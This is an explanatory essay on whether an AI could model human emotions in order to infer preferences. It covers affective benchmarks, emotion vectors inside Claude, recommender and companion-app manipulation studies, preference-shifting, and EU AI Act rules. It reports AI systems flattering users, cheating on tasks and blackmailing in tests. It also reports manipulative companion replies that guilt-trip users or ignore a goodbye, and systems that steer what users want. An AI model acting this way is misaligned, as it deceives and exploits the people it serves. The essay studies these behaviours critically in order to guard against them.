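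Robbie would need such a model to recognise from a description of the quarrel that Harriet is angry, and to predict how likely she is to slap Alice. If Harriet does slap her, the model should also be able to infer that Harriet probably doesn't want Alice hurt. Most tests concern naming emotions, but a model could do well at that and still be poor at predicting acts or correcting inferences about preferences.

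*Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) is a useful starting point because it tests several links between events and emotions. In one story, Amy applies to two colleges and wants to attend the local state college. The story also includes how much influence she thinks she has, which college accepts her and how she feels. The researchers hid one of these facts and asked what it was. For example, if the state college accepts Amy and she is joyful, which college did she want?

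They used a language model to turn 20 such situations into 1,280 questions, half of them with a picture of a facial expression. They put the questions to 567 people and to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The scores below are for the questions without pictures, and show how often one person agreed with the majority of the others and how often each model agreed with the majority of people.

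| What the question asks for | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| What the person wanted | 86% | 89% (GPT-4) |
| Whether she felt in control | 73% | 87% (Claude 3.5) |
| Her emotion | 64% | 62% (Claude 3.5) |
| What happened | 92% | 81% (GPT-4) |
| Whether she thought the outcome was safe | 70% | 61% (Claude 3.5) |

The emotion question had four possible answers and the others had two, so guessing would score 25 or 50 per cent. GPT-4 got its 89 per cent when the researchers told it to reason step by step, and scored 71 per cent without that instruction. Pictures usually helped the models name emotions, but in one set of stories they reduced Claude's score for working out what had happened from 87 to 73 per cent.

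The study also casts some doubt on simple hand-written rules. The researchers labelled each story in advance with the emotion that appraisal theory led them to expect. In the stories about safety and expectation, these labels matched the majority's choice of emotion only 41 per cent of the time, while individual people matched it 69 per cent. EMA has more variables than the two used for these labels, so it might have done better.

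Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five standard tests to six models, including ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people. The human figure came from the tests' original validation studies, so the people and the models did not take them under the same conditions. The models may also have seen some of the published questions in training.

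The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may not share their weaknesses. A higher score on the first study's questions would still show only that a model agrees with most people, who may be wrong about how someone like Amy feels.

### Emotions inside a language model

A model might pass these tests by matching words, without any general idea of anger. To find out, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied the internal activity of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories about each of 171 emotions and recorded its activity as it processed them. For each emotion, they averaged the activity and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This left a pattern characteristic of that emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

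The patterns also appeared in response to new text. A message from someone whose coworker had taken credit for her work and been promoted for it activated the "angry" pattern without mentioning anger. In another test, a user said she felt great after taking a painkiller. When the researchers raised the stated dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" pattern became stronger. The model had evidently detected the danger, but the user was not terrified, so Robbie could not infer a person's feelings directly from these patterns.

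The patterns are arranged much as people arrange emotions. The main dimension along which they differ correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness, and the second correlated at 0.66 with ratings of intensity. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) also found an organised emotional space inside language models, which held across eight collections of text in five languages. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) investigates whether Claude's emotion vectors have equivalents in freely available models. It uses stories by two models, because a pattern may partly reflect the habits of the model that wrote them.

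Claude can also keep different people's emotions apart. When a text described two people with different emotions and later mentioned one of them again, the pattern for that person's emotion reappeared. So a model could in principle distinguish Harriet's anger from Alice's fear.

Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence that the model continuously tracks anyone's emotional state, as Robbie does with his decay equation. The model seems to look back at earlier text when an emotion becomes relevant. They trained a detector to find a lasting record of 15 emotions in specially written dialogues. The detector was right 76 per cent of the time when a speaker was hiding her emotion, and 39 per cent when she was talking about something neutral, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. But in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably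 learned quirks of the dialogues.

The patterns also affect what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the "hostile" pattern while the model was considering certain activities, it became less inclined to choose them. Strengthening the "blissful" pattern had the opposite effect. Emotion patterns also influenced how often the model flattered users, cheated on tasks or used blackmail in tests. The researchers stress that this does not mean the model feels anything.

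Russell expected a robot to learn about people's tempers without developing a temper itself. Designers would have to check whether this is true of a language model. The same study is somewhat reassuring, because the patterns at the end of a user's message were only weakly related to those at the start of the model's reply. Even when a user was rude, the model prepared a caring answer.

### From naming an emotion to correcting an inference

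Naming Harriet's anger doesn't tell Robbie what she will do. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared the predictions of models such as GPT-4o with a large set of real human decisions, and found that the models predicted more rational choices than people made. This would be a serious fault in Robbie, because the more rational he expects Harriet to be, the more readily he will conclude from one slap that she is sadistic.

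Liu and colleagues also tested what the models would infer from other people's decisions. The models agreed closely with human judges, because people also tend to assume that others act rationally. This is the closest existing test to what Robbie has to do, but it did not focus on emotion. Agreement with human judges is also not enough, because a model that shares their assumption of rationality could agree with them perfectly and still mistake an act of temper for a considered choice.

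Inferring preferences from behaviour is hard for language models even when emotion is not involved. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) tested whether models could notice habits such as going to the sink before using a knife. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models tested, identified only about 63 per cent of preferences of one type from demonstrations.

| Ability | What Robbie would conclude | Evidence for language models |
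|---|---|---|
| Naming an emotion | Harriet is angry | Often as good as people on written tests |
| Predicting an act | She may well slap Alice | Models expect too much rationality, but the test did not focus on emotion |
| Correcting an inference | She probably doesn't want Alice hurt | No direct test seems to exist |

Gandhi and colleagues' question about what Amy wanted doesn't test the last ability, because her joy is a reliable clue to what she wanted and nothing she does in the story misrepresents her wishes. A proper test would need acts that do misrepresent a person's wishes. Researchers could write pairs of stories in which a parent gives a child the same slap, one with a provocation and one without, and ask what the parent wants for the child. Some of the parents should be cruel, or a model could score well by always answering that the parent means well.

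A better test would check the answers against what people did later. In the internet version of the ultimatum game, most of those who rejected an unequal offer still rejected it the next day. Researchers could run a new version and ask a model to predict who would change their mind, based on what each person wrote at the time. A model that attributed every refusal to temper would do badly.

### Combining the three sources

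Designers can use each source for what it does best. A language model could read the scene and estimate how much the homework matters to Harriet, what she expected and how much she blames Alice. A short hand-written formula could turn these ratings into a level of anger that fades over time. Records of behaviour could show how strongly anger affects what she does, and designers could then use Bayes' rule to interpret the slap. *An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective language model game agents* tested part of this on an older model, GPT-3.5, by asking it to appraise a situation before naming the emotion. The model's score depended on how the researchers asked.

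In this arrangement, Robbie's designers could see where a mistake came from. Suppose the language model gives importance as 10, expectation as 0.8 and blame as 1, so Harriet's anger comes to 8. If it gave blame as 0.5 instead, her anger would come to 4, and Robbie would make only half the allowance he should. Half the allowance was enough to protect a caring Harriet when Robbie had seen all 20 provocations, but not when he had a record of only two slaps.

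### Are machines still at a disadvantage?

Russell wrote in 2019 that machines are at a disadvantage with emotions because they cannot simulate an experience internally to find out how it feels. Language models no longer seem to have this disadvantage when naming emotions in written situations. They got this knowledge from outside, as he said machines would have to, but from ordinary text rather than a purpose-built theory. It is unclear whether the emotion patterns inside Claude amount to a kind of simulation.

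His remark may still hold for inferring preferences. Knowing how someone feels doesn't guarantee a good response. After a sycophantic update, for example, GPT-4o fuelled users' anger.

Text may also be a biased source. People write more often about the evening someone lost her temper than about the evenings she kept it, so a language model may learn mostly from outbursts. If it inferred that angry parents usually hit their children, it would treat a slap after a provocation as normal and be too slow to recognise a cruel parent.

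## Could the model be used to manipulate people?

If Robbie knows that, when angry, Harriet does things she doesn't want to do, he can wait before helping her do them. Someone who wanted her to resign could use the same knowledge to decide when to provoke her.

Gorman and Armstrong argue that a machine is more dangerous with information about people's irrationalities than with information about their values. Suppose a shop's sales program has only one fact about Harriet, that she likes strong coffee. To get her money, it has to offer her coffee she will enjoy. If its only fact is instead that she spends carelessly after a quarrel, it can sell her almost anything at the right moment, and it has no way to find something she wants.

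They conclude that machines should learn values directly instead of learning people's biases first and then deducing values from behaviour. Russell proposes the latter. The warning applies even if the designers mean well, because a machine that is still learning what people want doesn't yet have the right goal but may already be able to influence them.

But the advice is hard to follow, because a machine can't infer preferences from behaviour without some assumption about mistakes. If designers supply people's judgments of which acts were mistakes, the machine will also learn from those judgments when people are likely to make mistakes.

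### A recommender that learns people's weaknesses

Gorman and Armstrong illustrate the danger with a simulated program that recommends one video a day. It chooses from 1,000 new videos and earns a point if the user watches its choice to the end.

Each video has five numbers for things people care about, such as genre and characters, and five for tricks, such as cliffhangers. Each user has five matching numbers for her preferences and five for her susceptibility to the tricks. The preference gap is the sum of the squared differences between her preferences and the video's features, and the weakness gap is the same sum for the tricks. The smaller the gaps, the more likely she is to finish the video:

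P(she watches to the end) = exp(−preference gap − weakness gap)

Only the preference gap affects what she gets out of it:

value to her = 10 − 100 × preference gap

A value of 0 is what she would have got from doing something else. Here are two invented videos.

| | Suits her tastes | Plays on her weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Preference gap | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Weakness gap | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Chance that she watches to the end | 46% | 77% |
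| Value to her if she does | +6 | −3 |

A program that earns points for completed views will recommend the second video, although she would be better off doing something else.

The researchers compared programs that started with different information, and averaged the results over 150 simulated users. Each program generated a thousand hypothetical users, used Bayes' rule to work out which of them best matched the simulated user's viewing so far, and picked the video she was most likely to finish. For comparison, another program was given the user's preferences and always chose the video she would like best.

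| Program | Videos watched to the end | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks views, knows preferences and weaknesses | About 77% | About −2.4 |
| Seeks views, knows nothing about the user at first | Under 40%, then rising | Negative |
| Chooses what the user would like best | About 46% | About +3 |

Two other programs sought views, but one began knowing only users' preferences and the other only their weaknesses. The one that knew preferences did the least harm at first, but its choices got worse for users as it discovered their weaknesses. The other began by exploiting weaknesses as much as it could, and its choices improved as it learned what users liked. Both moved towards the same result, −2.4.

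The model therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one Gorman and Armstrong draw. Keeping a program ignorant of people's weaknesses protects them only until it has watched them long enough to learn those weaknesses. The lasting difference, between −2.4 and +3, comes from the program's goal. Some of the danger also comes from the researchers' assumption that tricks make people watch but never add to their enjoyment.

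An emotion model could still speed up the harm. In another version, the program learned one of the user's ten numbers each time she rejected a video, as a person might by noticing where she stopped watching. It soon did almost as well as the program that had known all ten from the start. A program that could tell Harriet stopped because she was angry would learn more from each rejection.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

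Companion apps offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, and many earn more when people stay longer. People often say goodbye to these chatbots before leaving, which gives the app a chance to respond. In records from three chatbots, between 12 and 23 per cent of conversations included a goodbye.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion before saying goodbye. The researchers repeated this 200 times for each app, and two people judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative.

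In five of the six apps, 37.4 per cent of the 1,000 replies to a user's goodbye were manipulative. The share ranged from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some ignored the goodbye. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies in 200 attempts.

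The audit used GPT-4o to simulate users, so it could not measure the effect on real ones. The researchers therefore built a chatbot using GPT-4 and paid 1,161 adults to talk to it for 15 minutes. Each participant then sent a goodbye message, received one of six replies at random, and could leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages from the participant | Further seconds |
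|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| A pretended grip on the participant's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| A complaint about an unanswered question | 1.46 | 55 |
| Surprise that the participant is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| A plea not to leave | 0.93 | 42 |

All five manipulative replies kept people talking for longer, but apparently not because they enjoyed it. Participants' ratings of their own feelings suggest that the hint kept people talking by making them curious, and that anger led people to send more messages after each of the five replies. Many wrote back to complain or to be polite. In a sample of those who wrote back, 75 per cent repeated that they were leaving.

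If people send a chatbot more messages after it grabs their arm, a learner that treats extra messages as approval would infer that they like being grabbed. This is the same mistake as treating angry replies on Twitter as a sign that users enjoyed the posts. An emotion model could correct it by attributing some of the messages to anger. But a company that wanted more messages could use the same model to find which remarks provoke the most anger.

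The hint was the most effective reply and also among the least resented. De Freitas and colleagues showed the replies to another 1,137 people and asked, on a scale from 0 to 100, whether they would stop using such an app. The average answer was 74 for the grip on the arm and 70 for the plea, compared with 46 for a neutral reply. The hint averaged 43, so fear of losing customers would give a company little reason to stop using it.

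These experiments covered a few minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot, not weeks of use. The researchers also do not know whether the companies wrote the manipulative replies deliberately or whether the replies emerged from training. Either way, the replies in the experiment worked without any information about the person receiving them.

### Making people easier to satisfy

A machine can also satisfy someone by changing what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem by giving each person a "cognitive state" that covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The machine's actions can change this state.

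In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them, and the first one is worth −100 to him. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that is worth +100. If showing him nothing is worth 0, the total after three is:

−100 + 100 + 100 = +100

A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him, even though he would have objected beforehand. Bob will then be satisfied, so asking him would not reveal a problem.

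Robbie could use an emotion model to find similar shortcuts. In the earlier formula, anger is importance × expectation × blame. If Robbie's goal were to keep Harriet satisfied, he could help Alice with her homework or persuade Harriet that the homework doesn't matter. Reducing its importance to Harriet from 10 to 2 would cut her anger at the next refusal by 80 per cent, even though Alice would still not have done any homework.

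Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which version of a person should judge the machine's actions, and found problems with all of them. Relying on the person's first state can trap them in it. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one. A machine could instead act only when every version of the person would prefer the result to that of doing nothing. That rules out converting Bob, but it also rules out much useful help. A furious Harriet and a calm one may disagree about the resignation letter, and Robbie could not take any action on it that either of them objected to.

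Having the machine plan only a short way ahead doesn't solve the problem either. It can prevent a slow campaign of persuasion, but it also makes the machine ignore the long-term harm of quick tricks such as clickbait. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a complete theory of whose wishes count.

### What EU law says about recognising emotions

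The European Union's AI Act restricts emotion recognition mainly according to where it happens. Article 5, in the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, bans selling or using AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies to inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice, so a program that judged an employee's mood only from the wording of her emails would seem to fall outside it. The ban also doesn't seem to cover inferring people's intentions, although the Act's definition of emotion recognition includes them.

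Emotion recognition that the Act permits counts as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must, among other things, manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. A 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed these requirements but kept the workplace and education ban.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
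| Duty to tell people that a system is recognising their emotions | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for permitted, high-risk emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |

According to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, whoever uses the system has the duty to tell people. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) gives the date when this and the other duties in Article 50 began. The amending law did not postpone this duty, though it gave some older systems longer to meet a separate duty to mark AI-generated content.

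High-risk systems on the market before December 2027 will have to comply only if their designs change significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs don't change.

The ban would not apply if Robbie read Harriet's face at home, but he would count as high-risk. Except for medical or safety reasons, her employer could not use him to read her face at work, even to check whether she had written a resignation letter in anger. The ban protects employees from intrusion but also prevents some uses that might help them.

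The Act separately bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions, but only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. De Freitas and colleagues think the companions' goodbyes fit the Act's description of manipulation, but a regulator might struggle to show that a minute or two of unwanted conversation was significant harm. Another ban covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a social or economic situation, not those due to anger or fear.

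### Would a coarse model be safer?

A defender of Russell's proposal can reply that Robbie needs an emotion model only to discount misleading evidence, which takes less personal information than manipulating someone. In the earlier calculations, Robbie often needed only a rough figure for the effect of anger to infer that Harriet was caring, and he did not need to know which remarks hurt her most.

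The recommender simulation also supports the reply. A program that had a general model of how preferences and weaknesses affect viewing, but no information about the particular user, at first got users to finish less than 40 per cent of its videos. A program with full information about the user got them to finish 77 per cent, so personal information roughly doubled the completion rate in the simulation.

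General knowledge can be enough to manipulate people, as the companion experiment showed with a single sentence sent to hundreds of strangers. Someone can also use Robbie's rough model of anger to influence Harriet's behaviour. If a provocation makes her nine times as likely to lash out, anyone who wants her to lash out can provoke her.

A coarse model doesn't mean that Robbie can observe less. He still has to count the provocations that Harriet lets pass, so he has to observe ordinary family life as well as the quarrels. But his designers could limit what he keeps. To judge whether Harriet is caring, he could keep a record that she slapped Alice after 8 of 20 provocations and delete the recordings. He could also delete his estimate of her anger once she had calmed down. These limits would make it harder for him, or for anyone who stole his data, to learn exactly how to upset her.

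They would not help if Robbie's goal were to keep Harriet talking or spending, because he could learn her weaknesses again by watching her. His designers would also have to restrict how he uses his estimate of her anger. He could use it to interpret what she does and to decide when to wait, but not to choose actions for their effect on her mood. This would rule out provoking her, but it would also rule out suggesting that she leave the room to calm down. Designers could allow such suggestions if Harriet had agreed to them when calm and could ignore them when angry.

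A company could promise all this and break the promise without its customers noticing. Outside researchers could check by adapting the companion-app audit. They could send a system the same request from simulated customers, some calm and some angry, and see whether the angry ones got offers that were better for the company and worse for the customer.
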